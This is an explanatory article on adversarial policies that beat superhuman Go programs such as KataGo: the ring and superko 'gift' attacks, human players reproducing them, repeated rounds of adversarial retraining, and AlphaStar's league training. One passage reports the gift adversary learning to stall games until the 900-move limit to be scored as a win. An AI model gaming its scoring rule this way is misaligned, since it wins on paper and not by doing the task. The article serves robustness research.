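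The small ring of stones around a single eye shouldn't cause this error, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and such rings appear in almost every game. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, with a notable case only every few years in top professional play. Even 0.1% of KataGo's 57 million training games would be 57,000 games, so the training data may have included thousands of these rings. But training does little to replace a shortcut that gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of games.

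The post's author doubted that this explanation was complete, since KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that those problems don't contain a large ring, which is a reason to suspect the ring itself. He had also edited positions that KataGo misjudged, and in many of them the misjudgment disappeared when he broke the ring, even when the stones inside remained surrounded. It made no consistent difference whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the inner stones.

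These edited positions are good evidence that the closed shape triggers the error. The counting procedure is a conjecture that Wu inferred from the network's design and the pattern of its mistakes, not from its weights. He was more than 70% confident that the general cause is a convolutional network combined with too few examples, even if some details of his explanation are wrong. He also estimated how often rings occur, and supported the estimate by noting that KataGo's evaluations of many rings changed dramatically within two months after its training games began to include a small share of such positions.

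Wang and colleagues note that KataGo's network receives liberty counts from a hand-written algorithm as part of its input, which was meant to prevent earlier programs' failure to recognize when a group was about to die. This complicates the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a network given the full count for every group would not need to work it out. But the network also has to judge which group will win a fight, and that depends on eyes and on liberties that the players could gain or lose later. It could make the same kind of double-counting error there.

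Double counting would also affect how KataGo judges the opponent's rings. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player pointed to a position with similar circular shapes in which KataGo started a complicated ko fight instead of killing a large adversary group. If that group was a ring, KataGo may have done this because it overestimated the group's safety. Another player replied that a program that hasn't learned a concept will probably err in both directions. Such errors would be harder to explain by overcounting alone.

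The hypothesis does not specify how much of the misjudgment comes from convolution and how much from self-play. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer, a network design that lets distant points exchange information directly, would do better. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the original adversary later won 2.5% of its games against a transformer-based Go program at 512 visits, so convolution is unlikely to be the full explanation.

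### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They prepared pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a complete ring. They made each pair by recoloring one stone or two neighboring stones, or by moving one stone a single point. They chose changes that didn't affect the best moves, which groups were alive, or who was winning. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently.

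Each layer has many channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board between the position with the ring intact and the one with it broken. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The same channels stood out in a simple position the researchers constructed and in one from a real game. In a third pair, where the ring was alive in both positions, the difference was still visible but weaker. As a check, the researchers also made a small change to a position whose ring was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

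A later version of the network, whose training had included rings, differed from the original in the same channels at layer 26 when given the same ring position. Across all activations, the two versions were similar up to about layer 11 and differed much more clearly from around layers 16 to 22. The error may therefore start before layer 26 and have its clearest effect in the channels there.

The researchers measured the difference at layer 26 in only a few positions. Its role in the misjudgment is less certain than the difference itself, because they observed the channels without altering them. Evidence that the channels matter would be much stronger if editing them made KataGo evaluate rings correctly. The study also doesn't directly test Wu's counting procedure. A network that recognized rings in some other way and wrongly treated them as safe could show the same pattern.

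### Other Go programs

If the cause is a design and training method that many Go programs share, the attack should work on programs other than KataGo. Wang and colleagues tried the cyclic-adversary, with no further training, against two open-source programs:

- Leela Zero, at up to 40,000 visits per move, lost 8 of 132 games, or 6.1%.
- ELF OpenGo, at 80,000 visits per move, lost 5 of 142 games, or 3.5%.

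With these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, so the researchers expect that both were playing at a superhuman level. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies.

These win rates would be unremarkable for a strong player, but the adversary loses to novices. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent should win a share of about

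1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of their games. A 6.1% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 475 points and a 3.5% win rate to about 575, which would make the adversary a very strong player. If the real gap were 2,000 points, which is probably too small for a beginner facing a superhuman program, the adversary should win about one game in 100,000. The chance of winning even one of the 142 games against ELF OpenGo would be about 0.14%. The exact percentages are rough because there were so few wins, but ordinary good play can't explain them.

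*Adversarial policies in Go* shows wins against Leela Zero by 354.5 and 367.5 points. A 19×19 board has 361 points and the komi was 6.5, so the winner owned the entire board in both games. The researchers had turned off resignation, and the games lasted 625 and 778 moves.

Wu gave test positions with rings to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program based on AlphaZero, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He thinks the adversary won less often against other programs mainly because it had trained only against KataGo, though they may also happen to prefer moves that make a ring harder to form. Pelrine's success against Leela Zero supports this view, since he carried out the attack by hand and could adapt to the moves it actually played. One commenter on LessWrong had taken the low win rates as a sign that the weakness was mostly specific to KataGo, but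 withdrew the claim after Wu disagreed.

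## People who beat Go programs by hand

Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's game records, and he played without computer help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists his results. Most come from the KGS Go server, where he played under the same conditions as any other user against JBXKata005, a bot running a custom version of KataGo. The bot had no connection with the research team and was the strongest then available on the server. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

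The 15 games played by Pelrine, an amateur, are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%. Even 68% is far higher than ordinary play could achieve. By Wang and colleagues' rating estimates, the best human in the world should win about one game in 44 against KataGo at 512 visits.

Pelrine also beat the bot in handicap games, where the weaker player begins with extra stones on the board. He gave the bot three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. According to Wang and colleagues, a professional who received nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or program.

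Away from the server, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. KataGo was using a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament, which was probably at least as strong as the one the adversary had learned to beat. These two wins show that the attack can work by hand against a very large search, but they don't show how often it works. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, he won six of nine games.

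### How the games went

Pelrine followed the adversary's plan in each game, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result.

Playing White against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in its ring around that group. KataGo's mistake came later, when it failed to rescue the ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

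He took more risk against Leela Zero. He passed up a safe connecting move to close off the ring, which left weaknesses in his own surrounding stones. At move 156, Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but it did not do so and resigned at move 199.

The attack was harder to set up in the nine-stone game because the bot's handicap stones already surrounded the area where Pelrine wanted his inner group. By move 141 he had enclosed the ring, but so loosely that the bot could easily have made a living group inside or captured important stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227. A competent human would have punished such loose play, so Pelrine won these games by relying on the program's misjudgment rather than by outplaying it in a fight.

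### The reported score

The Financial Times brought Pelrine's result to a wide audience in February 2023. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* and PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* both credit the newspaper with the figure of 14 wins in 15 games, which matches the research team's own record. Both articles name the loser only as KataGo, but it was a single bot running a custom version of KataGo. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek complained that the news report didn't make clear which program had lost. The 14-of-15 figure also leaves out the handicap games and the three losses to Leela Zero.

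At least one other amateur had already reported beating a KataGo bot with the same attack, so Choi is wrong to call this the first human win against a Go program since Lee Sedol beat AlphaGo in 2016.

### Other players, and how much skill the attack needs

Wang and colleagues report that others have independently carried out the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang wrote that a player on the Chinese video site Bilibili appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones. Nick Sibicky, a Go teacher and strong amateur, demonstrated the attack in a video that prompted the MetaFilter discussion *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023).

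Weaker players had more mixed results. Go grades run from beginner kyu grades down to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades. A 5-kyu player is an average club player, and Pelrine, at 6 dan, is far stronger. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on the Online Go Server's forum, one player got KataGo to abandon a large group but still lost because they had neglected the rest of the board. Another posted a win against a KataGo bot that used only 50 playouts (roughly the same as visits) per move. A poster in RobertJasiek's thread mentions a success by a 5-kyu player, which is probably this win.

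Fifty playouts is fewer than the 64 or 128 visits at which researchers start to call KataGo superhuman. The game is therefore good evidence that an average player can exploit the misjudgment, but not that one can do so against a program stronger than any professional.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says its readers probably couldn't carry out the attack themselves, and compares Pelrine's rank to that of an international master in chess. The idea is easy to understand, but the attacker has to get the program to form a large ring and still keep enough territory elsewhere. The attacker also has to start filling the ring's liberties when the race is lost by an ordinary count, and trust that the program will play somewhere else.

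The adversary can beat KataGo with a beginner's general skill because it uses KataGo's network to predict the replies. A human attacker has to anticipate them from experience, and so needs to be a stronger player than the adversary. Consistent with this, *Champion Model Is No Go* reports that a novice who beat one of the team's adversaries could not beat KataGo with that adversary's strategy.

### What people knew before the machine found the attack

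KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals played against it and used it to analyze their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before their adversary did.

Some people already knew that programs misjudged rings. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu recalled that the problem was first found "in like 2020 or 2021", and that he had tested other programs for it at the time. A commenter in *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* remembered that players knew programs handled such groups poorly but could not consistently exploit this. So the new part of the adversary's attack was a method for producing the rings on purpose, in game after game, against a program that was searching deeply.

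Players had already found other weaknesses without an adversary. Early self-taught programs misread ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board by putting it in atari at every move. Programs also misplayed a complicated corner sequence called Mi Yuting's flying dagger. Tony Wang noted that developers had since added countermeasures for both. Players also used to find a game that a bot had lost and replay the key moves against it. To the team's knowledge, the cyclic attack was the first method that won consistently against top programs with substantial search without relying on repeating a particular sequence.

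People were unlikely to find the attack by chance, because large rings are rare in normal games and the attack can take a hundred moves or more. Anyone who used KataGo to analyze the idea would also have been misled, because KataGo would have rated the attacker's position as hopeless almost until the capture.

The attack seems to work only for someone who deliberately steers KataGo toward one kind of position, as one commenter argued in *How to Beat Superhuman AIs*. The commenter was answering others who compared the attack to the way poker beginners can confuse experts by playing unpredictably. KataGo easily beats ordinary weak players, the commenter noted, which it would not do if strange play were enough.

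### Lee Sedol's win in 2016

People have also beaten top Go programs without exploiting a known blind spot. In March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, played five games on even terms against DeepMind's AlphaGo. He lost the first three, won the fourth, and lost the fifth. ITPro's *AlphaGo emerges victorious in human vs AI Go battle* (2016) reports that Google called AlphaGo's defeat "very valuable" because it had revealed a problem that the programmers could fix.

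AlphaGo may therefore have had a real weakness in the kind of position that Lee reached. But he lost the next game, and nobody showed that the failure could be repeated. The score doesn't require a special explanation either, since a 4–1 result corresponds to a gap of about 240 Elo points, at which the weaker player should win one game in five.

### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. He played Black with a two-stone handicap in each game, an advantage that KataGo-style analysis put at about 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. The dates and results come from International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

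| Game | Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 17 | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 2 | July 19 | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | July 21 | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Shin had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could still examine 26,000 variations in that time. If these were visits, that is far more than older KataGo networks needed to play at a superhuman level.

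In the first game, Shin's estimated chance of winning was briefly above 99% before he made a serious error in the lower right corner. KataGo opened the second game with a long, intricate corner sequence, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without a mistake. He had planned to avoid fighting, but at move 102 he cut KataGo's large central group in two and gained an advantage from the battle that followed. In the third game he focused on securing territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

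The Korea Times reports that Shin spent months studying KataGo beforehand. Many experts had said that even one win would be a success, and some analysts thought he might need a six-stone handicap. Afterward he said, "AI's weakness seems to be that it is too perfect", and explained that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. He said he still wasn't confident he would beat it consistently with two stones.

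None of this suggests that Shin exploited a blind spot. He started with a lead of about 18.5 points and won his two games by 4.5 and 11.5, so KataGo gained roughly 14 points on him in one and 7 in the other. It played better than he did, but the board filled up before it could catch up. In Pelrine's games, by contrast, the program held a huge lead and lost it through a single capture. KataGo came closest to a misjudgment over Shin's cut in the second game, when it gave fighting a lower chance of success than waiting. But that was one good move against the program's advice, not a type of position that an opponent can bring about at will.

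Shin noticed that KataGo tends not to gamble, which may be a real limitation. KataGo's search models the opponent as a copy of itself, so it assigns little value to a trap that the copy would avoid, even if a tired human might fall into it. This probably makes KataGo less effective at coming from behind in handicap games, but it would not let a weaker player beat it on even terms. Shin said before the match that such a win was currently impossible.

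The two sets of games are hard to compare exactly, because they involved different versions of KataGo, and by 2026 KataGo had been learning from positions with rings for more than three years. Even so, the difference is large. The best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to win narrowly, while an amateur who knew about the rings could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

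### Is a program that loses this way superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the best Go programs are probably not superhuman, because strong amateurs can beat them. The post's title originally said that Go had been "unsolved", but it was changed after commenters objected that a game counts as solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go.

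A more substantial objection was that a machine had found the strategy. One commenter pointed out that finding it had taken a training run with 7% to 14% as much compute as KataGo's own, and that Pelrine was carrying out the strategy that run produced. PC Gamer joked that people might stand a chance against machines if they obeyed other machines closely enough. The post's author replied that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the source of the knowledge doesn't change the result. The author added that if someone beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with an opening a computer had found, the win would still be the player's. The commenter answered that this would be less clear if the player had trained a program on millions of queries to a simulated Carlsen.

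People can reasonably disagree about who deserves the credit, but Pelrine still beat the program without a computer's help, and he could have taught the method to another strong player.

The researchers still call the programs superhuman because of their ratings. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) presents the attack as evidence that superhuman programs can have blind spots, and Tseng and colleagues distinguish the programs' "incredible average-case capability" from their robustness. In the discussion where Wu explained the ring problem, another commenter called KataGo at 100,000 visits strongly superhuman "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

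KataGo's rating is a good guide to its results against professionals who simply try to play well, but it did not predict the KGS bot's results against Pelrine, who won 14 of 15 games. A human champion who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game, but a program that is no longer being trained repeats the error. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about ratings on Go servers, where people can play a bot many times and adjust while the bot stays the same.

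KataGo is superhuman in its general strength, but that doesn't mean no human can beat it. Pelrine's wins disprove Lee Sedol's description of Go programs, quoted by CHAI, as an "entity that cannot be defeated", for the versions Pelrine played. He has since beaten a repaired version by hand, using a different attack documented in *Adversarial policies in Go*.

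## Attempts to repair the Go programs

Tseng and colleagues examined three kinds of repair for the ring weakness and trained new adversaries that beat each one. They had expected Go to be one of the easier settings for making an AI system robust, because the programs are already far stronger than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. The weakness also looks easy to fix once people know about it, since a defender can capture the stones inside the ring before the ring itself falls. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur would manage this virtually every time.

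### What would count as a repair

Tseng and colleagues define a human-robust program with a thought experiment. An observer who knows everything about a game can have a person of ordinary skill choose some of the program's moves in its place. The program is not human-robust if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally turn a loss into a win. The observer decides when the person steps in because a person who had to spot every danger alone would need to understand the program's weaknesses in advance or play better than it throughout.

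One measure of how hard a program is to attack is the least compute that could train an adversary to win a chosen share of games against it, without using more compute per move than the program does. If the share is 50%, this can't exceed the compute used to train the program itself, because a copy of the program would win half the games. Any successful attack gives only an upper limit, since someone may find an attack that takes less compute to train.

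### Adding rings to KataGo's training games

Wu tried adversarial training, which means adding attacks, or positions taken from them, to a program's training games. According to Tseng and colleagues, from December 2022 Wu had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. KataGo plays both sides from there, and the results correct its evaluation of the ring. Wu later added other ring positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

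This repair worked against the original cyclic-adversary, whose win rate fell sharply after several hundred million more training steps and eventually reached zero.

Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had received about five months of the new training. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued with the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, each of which had received more than twice as much adversarial training. In the table, the adversary's compute includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

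| KataGo network | New adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's compute, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |

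The cyclic adversary for the December network trained against KataGo releases from August 2023 onward, switching to newer ones as they appeared. It almost always built the same shape inside the ring, whereas the original adversary had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect the adversary had to specialize because the repair had left fewer variants that worked.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the cyclic and gift adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of the time at 512 visits, lost all 200 games.

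Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary from the May 2023 retest and trained it against the May 2024 network. This took 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the estimated 41,511 used to train the KataGo network. The new adversary got KataGo to build a larger, more oblong ring. The researchers stopped the run while the adversary was still improving, because games against a deeply searching KataGo had come to require too much compute.

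This adversary also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained specifically against that network won 27%. The weakness therefore probably existed before the February repair, and the earlier adversary had settled on a less effective variant of the attack, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to its long training schedule and bad luck.

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. Against an unrepaired network, the original adversary won 72% of games even at ten million visits. But 56% at 65,536 visits is still a very poor result, since KataGo is far beyond the superhuman threshold at that setting.

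### The gift attack

The gift adversary beat the December 2023 network without using a ring. The attack depends on positional superko, which bans repeating an arrangement of stones on the board, regardless of whose turn it is. KataGo also supports other versions of the superko rule.

Take three neighboring points in a row, A, B and C. KataGo, playing White, has a stone on B, while A and C are empty. Black stones occupy all the other points next to A and B, and white stones occupy all the other points next to C. White can connect safely by playing C. The attack then goes like this:

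1. White plays A instead. The two white stones on A and B now have only one liberty, at C.
2. Black plays C and captures both stones.
3. Black's new stone has only one liberty, at B, so White would like to play there and recapture it. But this would leave a white stone on B with A and C empty, exactly as before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
4. White has to play elsewhere, and Black plays B to save the stone.

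Go players call this pattern "sending two, returning one". The adversary sets it up so that capturing the two stones revives one of its dead groups, and KataGo loses the game. Sacrificing the stones would be pointless even without the rule, since White's recapture would only restore the original position with Black to move.

KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves those rules make illegal. But that input covers only the current position, and the recapture is still two moves away when KataGo offers the gift.

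Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the research, Wu called the gift a blind spot of both the policy head and the value head, only two or three moves deep. He explained that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The same shape comes up fairly often in real games where it is harmless, because the players reached it by a different order of moves. He examined the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions didn't change with the superko rule. As with the ring, KataGo seems to have learned a shortcut that almost always works, and the adversary found a position where it fails.

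The attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more, because a short search is enough to reach the forbidden recapture. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand in March 2024, but *Adversarial policies in Go* lists KataGo as using only one visit in that game. According to the site, the technique requires more precision at higher visit counts and is hard for people to learn.

After the researchers disclosed the attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions. The adversary did worse against those networks, probably because it had specialized in steering the December network into those positions.

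Partway through training, the gift adversary learned to drag games out with long ko fights until they hit the 900-move limit, at which point the software scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues worried that it would learn to stall in positions that counted as wins at the limit but would be losses if play continued. When they began counting games that reached the limit as losses, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero only after they penalized stalling more heavily than the worst possible defeat.

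### Nine rounds of attack and defense

A single round of repair protects against the attacks that people have already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore repeated the process, hoping to run out of attacks. They started with the unrepaired 2022 network as the victim and the original cyclic-adversary as its opponent. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against the frozen adversary until the victim stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the newly frozen victim.

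The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. A self-play game provides twice as much data for the policy head as a game against the adversary, because the network learns from both sides, so about 10% of the policy data came from games against the adversary. KataGo's official training used a much smaller share of adversarial data.

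At 256 visits, each new victim soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included their games. Yet the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversaries played very weak Go.

The ninth victim then faced the ninth adversary, which won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. That adversary and all its predecessors together had used 26% as much compute as the victim. It relied on a ring around a very small group of stones. The repair also seems to have made the victim somewhat weaker overall, since the original 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, a gap of about 115 Elo points.

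The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, which made the victims they faced look robust. But the ninth adversary could beat every victim in the series. The weaker adversaries had probably just got stuck in training. If the experiment had ended after eight rounds, its last victim would have looked much safer than it was.

The ninth adversary came from training against all the earlier victims, an advantage that an outside attacker might not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary that had never played those intermediate versions. They started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings. The new adversary still learned a ring attack.

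The atari adversary is named for the many stones it leaves in atari while the victim's stones form an elongated ring. The victim eventually fills the last liberty of its own ring. A human could avoid this by playing almost anywhere else, for instance by capturing some of the stones in atari.

The atari adversary, trained with less than 5% of the victim's training compute, won 81% of its games against the ninth victim when the victim searched with 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won 4%, and more training no longer helped. Another new adversary, which started from the fully trained original adversary, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed when the victim searched more.

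These failures are the best evidence that the nine rounds helped. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the unrepaired network at high visits, but neither of the new adversaries learned to do this against the ninth victim. The ninth adversary did beat it at high visits, so the protection was incomplete.

Tseng and colleagues also measured how much extra search helps by comparing a program's improvement against an adversary with its improvement against a copy of itself that used a fixed amount of search. By this standard, the repaired programs overcame the gift and atari attacks fairly efficiently, but they needed more search to beat their strongest ring-building adversaries than to beat the copies of themselves.

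### Replacing the convolutional network

The attack works on many Go programs, and Wu had suggested that their convolutional networks might be part of the reason. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead. It learned through self-play, without any games from convolutional programs.

The new program was slower to train than a convolutional one and weaker for the same amount of computation. At 32,768 visits, its estimated strength was about that of the best humans, based on matches against KataGo and games on the KGS server. It also won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at that setting.

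The transformer program was also vulnerable. After further training against it, the original cyclic-adversary won 78% of its games, even when the program used 65,536 visits. The rings tended to enclose smaller groups on a more crowded board than before, and a human expert could reproduce the attack. The transformer also misjudged ring positions on boards as small as 11×11.

The adversary used more than four times as much compute in total as the transformer it attacked, which had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The extra training against the transformer took about 409 GPU-days. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much compute it would take to attack a transformer from scratch, but it shows that a program without convolution can make the same mistake.

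That rules out convolution as the sole cause, but convolution may still contribute. Tseng and colleagues tested only one transformer, which had trained with less than 3% as much compute as the 2022 KataGo network. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem. Of the remaining possible causes, they consider self-play the most likely.

ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, gave more encouraging results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a ten-block version with a purely convolutional ten-block network. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players.

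The researchers took positions from 24 games between the original adversary and KataGo, choosing ones that already contained a ring. Each network played 30 games against the adversary from each position, or 720 in total. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and against ResTNet in 23.91%.

Ju and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the other network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Predicting 0 everywhere, which favors neither player, would score 1. ResTNet therefore made far fewer confident mistakes than the other network, but its predictions for these positions were still poor.

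ResTNet was also stronger in ordinary play, winning 60.9% of its games against a set of fairly small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional version. But the attack test used only the original adversary, which had never trained against ResTNet. KataGo's official repair had also stopped that adversary but failed as soon as someone trained a new one. ResTNet may also be vulnerable to a newly trained adversary.

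The convolutional network's result also complicates the argument that self-play is to blame, because the network learned entirely from human games and still lost to the ring attack most of the time. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the shortage of examples may matter more than where the games come from.

### Why a known attack is cheap to block

In the first of the nine rounds, the victim made nearly all its progress against the original adversary within 14 GPU-days, whereas training that adversary had taken 2,223 GPU-days. Over the whole experiment, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much compute on attack as on defense. By their totals, the nine rounds of attack took about 5,100 GPU-days, which implies roughly 280 for defense.

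A frozen adversary is easy to learn from because it sets the same kind of trap in game after game, and each loss is evidence that the victim's evaluation was wrong. The victim is also already strong and has only one weakness to correct. The adversary has to find a weakness without knowing what it looks like, then exploit it against a victim that searches more and more as training continues. The later games therefore take the most compute. When the atari adversary's training moved up to 1,024 visits, four times the earlier level, it needed slightly more than four times as much compute.

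This ratio limited the number of attacks that Tseng and colleagues could find and train against, even though it might seem to favor the defender. An attacker needs only one attack that works. The victims also failed to apply what they had learned when the adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. To a human these differences are minor and call for the same defense, but they could determine whether an attack on the victims worked.

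In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that the rings form a very large class of positions. Even an ordinary race to capture, he says, has an enormous number of variations. The two groups can have different numbers of liberties, some of them shared, and eyes of different sizes. There may be a ko, or a third and fourth group involved. All of these can also occur with a ring.

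Six such features with five possible values each would make 15,625 combinations. A repair that handled 99% of them would still leave about 156 that an adversary could look for. The real number of combinations is far larger, though a network presumably learns about many of them at once.

Wu gives an example of a good rule of thumb that can fail when a group forms a ring. An eye is usually false, meaning that the opponent can eventually destroy it, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But if the group loops back on itself, two eyes that look false can both be real, because the stones around them connect through the rest of the loop. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon. It confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it after a few examples, while a network seems to need many examples of each variation.

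Nearly all the attacks that Tseng and colleagues found, apart from the gift, are versions of the ring attack. This could mean that KataGo has one very large weakness that enough training would eventually remove, or that its way of learning leaves gaps however many examples it gets. Nine rounds are too few to tell which, but because the ring attack persisted through them, removing even a single large weakness would probably take a lot of training.

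Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a program completely. They suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate varied attacks, and training against a population of opponents instead of a single copy. Another option is to let the program keep learning while people attack it, so attackers could no longer practice against a target that never changes.

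### KataGo in 2026

In the undated Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying research problem unsolved, because the network still misjudges some configurations with a large enough ring.

KataGo has changed a lot since the last published attack. The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size, but larger and stronger KataGo networks were already appearing that month. Tseng and colleagues did not attack those because their modified software didn't support them.

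In 2026 KataGo also began moving to transformers. According to KataGo's updates, the first official release to support transformers came out on July 29, and the new models were stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The project uploaded the first transformers to its main training run on August 25 and began switching self-play to them. By mid-September training was going well, though the developers thought a training problem was keeping the new networks from reaching their full strength. The highest-rated network is now a transformer.

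Those ratings come from games between KataGo networks. They show that the new networks are stronger players, but none of the opponents plays to build a ring and exploit it. The KataGo project doesn't report any test against an adversary, and there appears to be no published attack on the 2026 networks.

It is hard to predict how such an attack would go. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested shows that the new design alone does not guarantee robustness. Unlike that program, KataGo has trained on ring positions for years, and its new networks may benefit from this and from their greater strength. Anyone can download the networks and train an adversary against them, so the question remains open mainly because of the computing power required and the work of adapting the attack software.

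## AlphaStar: training against exploiters, and the human players who still beat it

KataGo's developer repaired the program after outsiders found a weakness, whereas DeepMind made the search for weaknesses part of AlphaStar's training. Nine of the twelve agents in training were trained to find flaws in other agents, so about three quarters of the computing power went to this search. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes this method, called league training, and measures what its parts contributed.

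### How league training works

An agent that trains only against its latest version can keep beating its previous self without improving overall. DeepMind gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player that favors rock, then learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. A standard remedy is to train against an equal mix of all past versions, but DeepMind found that this didn't produce strong StarCraft II agents.

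AlphaStar first learned by imitation, predicting players' actions in 971,000 games by people in the top 22%, then in 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, which is close to professional level. The network usually received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units. After this stage, the agent outranked 84% of human players.

The agents then improved through reinforcement learning, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They would rarely discover some strategies by trial and error alone. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units will lose more games when it first builds aircraft, so it will probably stop building them before it learns to use them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore penalized agents for moving too far from human play, and sometimes rewarded the main agents for following a strategy taken from a human game.

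The league had three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents**, one for each of the game's three races, were the ones DeepMind wanted to end up with. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league, mostly ones they tended to lose to. The other 15% went to old main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, trained only to beat the main agents. If an exploiter was winning less than 20% of the time, it could practice on older copies of them. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion training steps, the system added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation agent. It then had to look for a weakness again.
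- **League exploiters**, two per race, looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. The system froze a copy when one beat every league player in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps. It then reset the exploiter with a probability of 25%.

The system never reset the main agents, but it saved a frozen copy of each one every 2 billion steps. By the end of the 44 days of training, the league had produced almost 900 players.

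An exploiter doesn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. Like the adversaries that beat KataGo, it can beat a strong agent and lose to weaker ones. DeepMind compares it to a practice partner who exposes a friend's flaws. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among main agents alone.

A matchmaking rule keeps sending an agent back to opponents that beat it. If w(B) is the agent's current win rate against player B, the probability that it plays B next is

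P(B) = (1 − w(B))^p / Σ (1 − w(C))^p

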